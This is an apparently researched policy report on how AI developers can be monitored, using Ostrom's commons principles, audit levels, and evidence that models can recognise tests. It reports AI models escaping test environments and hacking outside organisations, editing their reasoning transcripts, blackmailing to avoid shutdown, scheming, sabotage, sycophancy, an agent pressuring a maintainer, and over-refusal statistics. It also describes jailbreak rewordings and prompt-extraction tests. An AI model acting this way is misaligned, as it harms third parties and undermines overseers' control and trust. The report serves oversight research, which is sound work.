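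Monitoring also has to lead to penalties. In Maharashtra, India, three communities had graduated sanctions on paper, but only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well. There are exceptions, such as villages in Zimbabwe that preferred negotiating a consensus about water to punishing people. But those villagers also shared labour, churches and savings clubs, so they had many other reasons to stay on good terms.

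Singleton and Taylor, two critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss, thought such ties were the real explanation. In their view, Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another, which allowed them to set up monitoring and sanctions. A study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India fits this view, since people cooperated less where they had closer connections to towns and markets. Frontier developers are vulnerable to one another through public trust, but they also compete for the same customers and staff.

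Users often need outside help as well. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) found in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* that community management of a fishery was less durable without links to higher levels of government. Formal rules and cooperative values may also depend on each other. In *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, a later study that accounts for groups not forming at random, Rustagi found that groups achieved the best forest outcomes when they had both.

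### Beyond the village

Other critics object to the design principles as a method. Some think the principles concentrate on formal rules and treat communities as more united than they are. The political scientist Oran Young argued that a principle presented as universal should hold in every case. He preferred to diagnose each environmental problem and then choose institutions to suit it. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete and proposed treating the principles as conditions that make success more likely but don't guarantee it. They also noted that most of the harshest criticism was theoretical.

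They had no empirical answer to the objection about scale, because they had not analysed any large systems outside communities. They thought several principles could plausibly apply at higher levels of government. Their examples, which did not include monitoring, were fair sharing of costs and benefits, ways to resolve conflicts, participation in rule-making, and institutions nested inside larger ones.

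None of these studies tested monitoring among a few large companies that can keep their conduct secret. The users were mostly villagers, and outsiders could usually measure the damage even when nobody saw who caused it. The Ugandans who cut trees away from the monitors' paths could avoid their neighbours, but satellite images still showed the tree loss.

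## What is there to observe inside an AI developer?

Most of what happens inside an AI developer leaves traces only on the company's own computers. A monitor usually needs the company's consent to see those traces, unlike felled trees, which show up in satellite images.

A monitor would want to check eight things: how much computing power goes into training, what the models can do, how they tend to behave, whether the safeguards work, how the developer uses its models internally, how well it protects them from theft, what has gone wrong, and whether the developer follows its own safety policy.

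### What outsiders can see without permission

Released models are the easiest to check because anyone with an account can test their capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions. These tests can be informative. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that public benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out a cyberattack like the one by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

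But developers also have models that they don't release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions research models, unfinished versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Using these models internally leaves logs that staff can read, but outsiders normally see nothing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that such models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's concern that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models.

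Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which show up in satellite images, planning applications and electricity demand. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a company has, but they can't easily tell how the company divides it between training, research and serving customers. The company's own records could show this. Brundage and colleagues call tracking this use systematically "compute accounting", and point out that a gap in the records could mean the company is hiding a training run or doesn't fully understand its own activities.

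A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so even the company can miss a theft, although its access logs may contain a trace. Unauthorised use can also stay hidden for a while. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to a new model called Mythos. Members of a private online forum gained access the same day, reportedly through a contractor's credentials, and kept using the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg revealed this using a source, documents and a live demonstration.

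Incidents that damage other people's systems also leave traces in those systems. The victims may notice the damage without knowing whose model caused it, and the public may never hear about it unless a victim discloses it or a law requires the developer to report it.

A developer's safety policy is usually public, but the evidence that the company follows it is mostly in private test records, emails and minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers largely on published documents and their answers to a questionnaire. An index like this can compare policies and show when a document is missing. For example, Brundage and colleagues cite a TechCrunch article from April 2025 about OpenAI releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It is much harder to tell from a published report whether the tests it describes were thorough. Journalists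 can ask, but companies don't have to answer. After the July 2026 attack, the newsletter Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model responsible met the "Critical" standard in the company's policy, and got no reply that day.

The table lists where each kind of monitor could look. "With access" means that the developer has agreed to give access or, for a safety institute, that a law requires it. What an employee sees depends on their job.

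| What to check | Rival developers | Industry body | Safety institute | Outside evaluator | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimates from chips and data centres | Members' reports | Estimates; company records with access | Estimates; company records with access | Computing logs and budgets |
| Capabilities | Released models; others with access | Members' test results | Released models; others with access | Released models; others with access | Internal test results |
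| Behaviour | Released models; others with access | Members' test results | Released models; transcripts with access | Released models; transcripts with access | Transcripts and reasoning records |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get past them | Members' reports | Attempts to get past them; design records with access | Attempts to get past them; design records with access | Design and test records |
| Internal deployment | Little without access | Members' reports | Logs and interviews with access | Logs and interviews with access | Daily use and logs |
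| Protection of weights | News of breaches | Members' warnings | News of breaches; security records with access | News of breaches; security records with access | Access logs and security procedures |
| Incidents | Damage to their own systems; public reports | Members' reports | Reports from victims and developers | Public reports; transcripts with access | Alerts and internal reports |
| Safety policy | Published documents | Published documents; members' reports | Published documents; decision records with access | Published documents; decision records with access | Meetings and decisions |

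### From the public interface to the staff

The lowest level of access is black-box access, in which a monitor sends requests through the interface that customers use and studies the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access.

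*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains the limits of monitoring a model only by sending it requests and reading its answers. Nobody can try every request, so the monitor has to guess which ones matter and easily misses rare failures. The monitor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

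A refusal is especially hard to interpret from outside. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may have worked. Monitors can find out which by testing a version with the safeguards removed or reduced. Such a test also shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

At the next level, a monitor can study how the model reaches its answers. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. But these records can be incomplete or misleading. Sam Manning, another GovAI researcher, told the reporters that OpenAI's models had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts during the July incident.

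A monitor can also examine the calculations inside the model. Casper and colleagues call partial access to these calculations grey-box access and full access white-box access. With full access, a monitor can calculate which changes to a request would make the model fail, rather than guess. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model, because the monitor could run its analyses on a system that prevents it from copying the weights.

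Even with complete access to a model, monitors can't tell whether the company followed its safety policy or whether it has other models. To find out, they need access to documents and staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Their examples include source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add computing records, incident reports, board minutes, emails approving a release, and interviews with staff, who can explain how decisions are made in practice.

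### Four levels of audit assurance

An audit's findings can be correct for one model but not for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might test a well-controlled public product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

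| Level | Length and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface to several versions, reasoning records, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
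| 3, high | Years; all models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

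In terms of the inspection game, the assurance levels describe what it would take to raise the chance of detection. At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them, so it could probably hide a training run.

When Brundage and colleagues made the proposal in January 2026, they thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest would be small for a frontier developer. Secrecy and a shortage of proven methods are probably larger obstacles than cost. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but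 they are also well placed to know its limits.

The levels also differ in how independent the auditors must be. Level 1 requires standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit itself.

In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's controls work. That description could cover both a three-week check through the interface and a multiyear inspection.

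### When a model recognises the test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

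The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guessed would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it treats a situation as real, but in only 1 percent when it treats it as a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent of them. If it also mistakes 20 percent of real situations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 percent of real situations, about three times the rate the monitor measured. These figures are invented. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently when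 they recognise one.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments whose effects varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

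Reading a model's answers may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights and found internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal activity may partly reflect subject matter, which tends to differ between test questions and ordinary conversations.

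Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned (prone to pursue aims its developer did not intend). The model's output had referred to being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Records of real use would help, but the developer holds them.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

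OpenAI's own staff were the first to notice anything. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security alert on 27 June led responders to related activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a service failed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

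The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and informed the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting inside OpenAI.

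An audit of OpenAI's public products probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Level 3 monitoring would have had a better chance. But OpenAI's staff already had access to the evidence and didn't recognise its importance, so a monitor also needs people who understand what they see and can get a test stopped.

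OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. By the next day, the company had found six runs in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic and its testing partner had missed it for about three months. Anthropic notified the partner and the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the access either.

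Six runs in 141,006 are easy to miss. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for a 50 percent chance. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

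The models therefore often mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One correctly suspected it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. Test recognition can also fail in the other direction, when a model does real damage because it mistakes reality for a test.

Meta also disclosed a testing incident, which Infosecurity Magazine reported on 6 August. By the end of September, Mascellino had counted four cases at Anthropic, and OpenAI had disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though the number alone doesn't show how serious they were.

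Public trackers depend on such disclosures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor. Its entry for the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role.

No rival developer was the first to notice the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's first three incidents, but OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations Anthropic's models had broken into might still not know.

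## What can developers learn by testing each other's models?

Rival developers employ people who know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, though no rival discovered the attack on Hugging Face. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers. The companies wanted to find problems their own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

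### What each company could reach

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market. OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not interrupt the tests, which gave the testers slightly more than ordinary black-box access.

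OpenAI used its existing tests with few changes and warned against sweeping conclusions. It wanted to learn what kinds of troubling behaviour the models would attempt under pressure, and did not try to estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

| Behaviour | Tester | Claude models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Both scored a perfect 1.000 | o3 also scored 1.000 |
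| Putting a business's instructions before a user's | OpenAI | Best results | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors | o3 and o4-mini strong, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Refused up to 70 percent | Refused far less, made more errors |
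| Scheming | OpenAI | Low for Sonnet 4, higher for Opus 4 with reasoning on | Low for o3, higher for o4-mini |
| Cooperating with misuse | Anthropic | Both fairly resistant | o3 resistant, the other three often helped |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Most frequent in Opus 4 | Most frequent in GPT-4.1 |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | Under 1 percent for Sonnet 4 | About 4 percent for o3 in extreme cases |

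### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested whether the models followed their instructions. A business that builds on a model usually gives it hidden instructions, which should take priority over what a user types. OpenAI put a password in those instructions and tried to get the models to reveal it. The Claude models did very well overall, though Opus 4 once recognised the trick but printed the password while explaining its decision to withhold it.

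A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions reworded to be about the past. They would answer a question about the most effective tactics for promoting racism if the tester asked which tactics had worked historically. o3 resisted this rewording better.

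An automated grader scored the answers, and OpenAI reported the average score of the most harmful tenth. This measure is sensitive to rare failures. A model that gave in completely to one disguise in every 20 and resisted the rest would score 0.5, although its average over all answers would be 0.95. A flawless model would also score 0.5 if the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in every 20 as harmful. OpenAI checked many of the failures by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer).

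The grader made more of these mistakes with Claude. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families with babies, old people and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants, such as credit history and references, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone.

In another test, the models had instructions to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer. Seven far-fetched messages, including one that named the model "Tutor of the Month", fooled none of the models. But a message that praised the model and invited it to show off its skills fooled most of them. The most effective message, in which the sender calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled all but one.

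OpenAI also asked the models factual questions with web browsing switched off. Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of the music questions and Opus 4 refused 62 percent, while each refused about 33 percent of the history questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more things up. On a general knowledge quiz, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

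Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model scores 15 − 30 = −15 and the bold one scores 50 − 100 = −50. If a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the bold one scores 25. A company that tests a competitor's model has its own view of this trade-off and has probably trained its own models to match.

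For the scheming tests, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, built 13 situations in which a model could get a better result by deceiving someone. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a powerful tool, then finds that the tool would help a great deal. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model and averaged the results. A model that schemes 65 percent of the time in one situation and never in the other twelve has the same 5 percent average as a model that schemes 5 percent of the time in all of them, so OpenAI also counted the situations in which each model schemed rarely or never.

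The two companies' models behaved almost the same overall. But when OpenAI's o3 planned to lie, it usually said so explicitly in its written reasoning, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while deceiving. Both sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which made the results harder to interpret.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes three methods. Automated agents built on Claude generated thousands of conversations in unusual settings. Researchers wrote scenarios by hand in which a model had the chance to do something harmful, such as leaking documents or blackmailing somebody. An automated investigator also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting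 about 100 turns.

The most worrying finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Claude Opus 4 resisted misuse better but still helped sometimes, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

All the models were sycophantic at times, flattering or agreeing with users too readily. Some objected to a simulated user's paranoid delusions at first but later endorsed them. All of them would also use blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

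Anthropic also measured how well the models could carry out sabotage without being noticed. Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long computer tasks in general. After allowing for that difference, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. Customers need the unadjusted result to judge how much damage a model could do, while the adjusted result may help researchers tell whether a model is unusually good at hiding what it does.

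Anthropic's researchers were not acutely worried that any of these models would cause a disaster through sabotage or loss of control. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

These results describe models from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before either report came out, and reported substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exercise, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's own claims about the improvements.

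### What self-testing had missed

By OpenAI's account, the exercise produced few surprises. OpenAI had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and thought the weaknesses Anthropic identified broadly matched problems it was working on. It had also published results showing that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. Anthropic's findings went further by showing that someone with bad intentions often didn't need a jailbreak.

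Anthropic's tests covered some situations that OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing and what OpenAI called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI valued these tests as a check on whether its models behaved well in less conventional settings. It also used the exercise to re-examine its own tests. Running a test on a competitor's model can reveal faults in the test itself. For example, a company whose own models refuse bluntly may not notice for a long time that its grader penalises tactful refusals.

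Findings about refusals also depend heavily on who designs the test. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused too many factual questions, while Anthropic found that o3 refused too often in extreme situations. Both could be right, since a model can refuse many questions about obscure facts and few requests in strange scenarios. But a reader who saw only one report would have been misled about which company's models were overcautious.

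In the exercise, the companies tested only those of each other's models that the public could already use. They didn't examine research prototypes, internal deployment, training methods, security or release decisions.

### A competitor as examiner

Developers often choose test questions that defeat their own models, which can distort comparisons with a rival's model. Suppose two models each fail against 10 percent of attacks, and an attack that works on one is no more likely than any other to work on the other. The developer of one model tries 1,000 attacks on it, keeps the 100 that work, and runs them on the rival's model. Its own model fails all 100 and the rival's fails about 10, even though the two are equally weak. If the developer then trains its model to resist 95 of those attacks, its model fails 5 and the rival's still fails about 10, which reverses the ranking.

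OpenAI acknowledged the first of these problems. Its staff had found the conversations for one test by hand while trying to make particular OpenAI models ignore their instructions, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on that test. It had also developed nearly all the scheming situations against its own smaller reasoning models.

Unfamiliar interfaces also distorted the results. OpenAI's models accept a separate layer of instructions from the software developer and Claude does not, so OpenAI left that layer out to make the comparison fairer. When the layer was included, o3's score on the tutor test rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's rose above 0.75. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of its tests also required writing the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's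 interface did not let outsiders do.

Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the material. This could have biased the results if Claude tends to prefer answers that resemble its own. Having people or a third company's model also score a sample would help detect this.

Each company also had commercial motives to exaggerate the other's faults or to keep quiet about them. Releasing both reports on the same day gave each company a reason to be fair, and perhaps also to soften its criticism. OpenAI, which had a new product to sell, mentioned GPT-5's improvements several times in its report, which would be odd for an inspector to do.

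Some evidence suggests that developers don't simply favour their own models. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, and OpenAI reported that Claude did better than o3 at following the right instructions. Findings like these deserve more weight than findings that favour the tester, because neither company had an obvious commercial reason to invent them.

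### Testing a rival without asking

A developer can also buy access to a competitor's public model and test it without an agreement. Researchers led by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often chose very differently. The researchers also used the scenarios to find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave.

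In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested its own models and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI for serious misbehaviour when acting on their own. As a warning, it cited a real case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code from a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

Testing models without their developers' cooperation covers many more companies than the 2025 exercise did, including two Chinese developers that might be hard to bring into a mutual agreement. The tester avoids months of negotiation and can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. A company that publishes a useful finding also gets the credit for it, so it is less tempted to leave the work to others.

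A developer testing a rival's model normally has to work with the rival's filters switched on and can test only the models the rival sells. Anthropic's 2026 tests included its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations. A competitor could not have run the same tests on that model without Anthropic's permission.

Even ordinary access depends on the other company's permission. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Developers have legitimate reasons for these terms, such as stopping competitors from copying their models. But unless the terms exempt safety testing, a company can also use them to shut out an unwelcome monitor.

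### The second round that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) added that the deal had reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. Neither company broke a promise, because the first exercise had not committed them to a second.

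Negotiating what a competitor may see is likely to be much harder than running the tests, especially if the agreement covers unreleased models. OpenAI found Anthropic's models fairly straightforward to test, and thought common tools and standards would make future rounds easier.

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) does not mention any commitment to test each other's models. The three companies were also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, which could move testing from the rival companies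 to those auditors.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would also assess its models and safeguards on site. A developer may find it easier to admit organisations like these than a competitor that could use what it learns to build a better product.

### Who could act on the findings?

The 2025 exercise easily meets part of Ostrom's fourth principle because the monitors were users of the shared good. But they mostly monitored products, which showed them only some of what the developers did, whereas a Valencian farmer at the canal could see a neighbour taking the water.

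OpenAI wrote that developers should "continue to hold each other accountable", but the exercise gave them few means of doing so. Anthropic could not fine OpenAI for selling a model that helped simulated terrorists, or make it withdraw the model, whereas the detectives who patrolled Japanese village commons could demand cash and sake from intruders on the spot. The exercise also did not specify how badly a model had to fail before its developer had to act. Anthropic could publish its findings and hope that OpenAI, its customers or a government would respond.

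OpenAI could improve its models, and it reported that GPT-5 was better in several areas that Anthropic had criticised. It attributed part of the improvement to a new training method and did not say that Anthropic's findings had changed the release. Customers could also choose another model, and VentureBeat reported that the companies hoped the results would help businesses do so. But a customer who wants a cautious model for medical advice may react to the reports very differently from one who is annoyed by refusals.

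As monitors, the companies were also more accountable for treating a model unfairly than for missing its faults. If OpenAI had treated Claude unfairly, Anthropic would have had the knowledge and the motive to object. But if OpenAI had missed a serious fault in Claude, Anthropic would have had no commercial reason to point it out. The public has the most to lose from a missed fault, but it had no part in choosing the tests or judging how well the companies carried them out. Anthropic did stress the value of publishing its test materials, which lets others check and reuse them.

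## What can an industry body see, and does competition law let it look?

OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate directly before they could test each other's models, and their talks on a second round failed at the contract stage. An industry body could spare developers some of that work, because its members would agree once on what to share and then keep sharing it. Frontier developers already have one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, and three developers are planning another with more ambitious tasks.

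### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that the Forum still had six members and had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

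According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole. The Forum is a business league under US tax law, the same category as a trade association, although it does not lobby. It identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies and governments share information, mainly about severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

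The Forum is therefore accountable to the users of the shared good, as Ostrom's fourth principle requires. The public has no comparable power over it. In their founding announcement, reproduced in the Forum's *Our purpose*, the four companies promised an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds, but *Our mission* mentions only the board of company representatives when it describes the Forum's governance.

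The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish their guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, show that they can build or deploy such models, and provide evidence that their safety reviews could delay or stop a release. They must also help fund the Forum's work for at least three years, which makes it harder for a new member to pressure the Forum by threatening to leave. But these are conditions for admission, and they don't include later inspections to check whether the safety reviews still work.

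Several major developers are outside the Forum. Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are not among its six members, though both signed the White House accord in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members either. Lack of capability probably doesn't explain their absence. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled more expensive American systems when it came out in July 2026. With several of the largest developers outside, the Forum would have trouble overseeing the industry, however honest its monitors were.

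### What the members tell each other

In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt the data a model learns from.
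- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who is behind an attempt, what methods they use, and the digital traces that would help another company recognise them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum tried a simple version of this before the agreement. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum arranged for researchers in similar jobs at other companies to hear about them.

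The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. For example, a company can use what it learns to repair its safeguards, improve its tests or train a model to close a known gap, but the list does not include advertising against the company that reported the flaw.

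Suppose researchers at one member company find that their model will answer a forbidden chemistry question if someone spreads it over several messages. They share the technique through the Forum. A second company tries it, finds that it works on its own model too, and trains the model to refuse. Both models are now safer. But the second company doesn't have to tell anyone that its model had the flaw, and customers may never learn that either model did.

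This kind of sharing is less prone to second-order free riding than inspecting a rival is. The first company has already found the flaw for its own purposes, so passing it on takes little extra effort, and it can expect useful information in return. If each of the six members reports 10 different flaws a year, each learns about 50 that it didn't find itself. A member that reports nothing still learns about the same 50, so members have some temptation to withhold reports, but in a group of six the others would probably notice.

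In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says this helped members make their models more secure. The Forum had also used the information to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose. It planned to let other frontier developers take part in a trial. The announcement doesn't include the number of flaws shared or fixed, so outsiders can't judge how much the members gained.

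### Sharing with rivals or reporting to the authorities

The Forum published a brief in May 2026 that distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is formal notice, usually required by law, to a government body after an event that meets defined criteria. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

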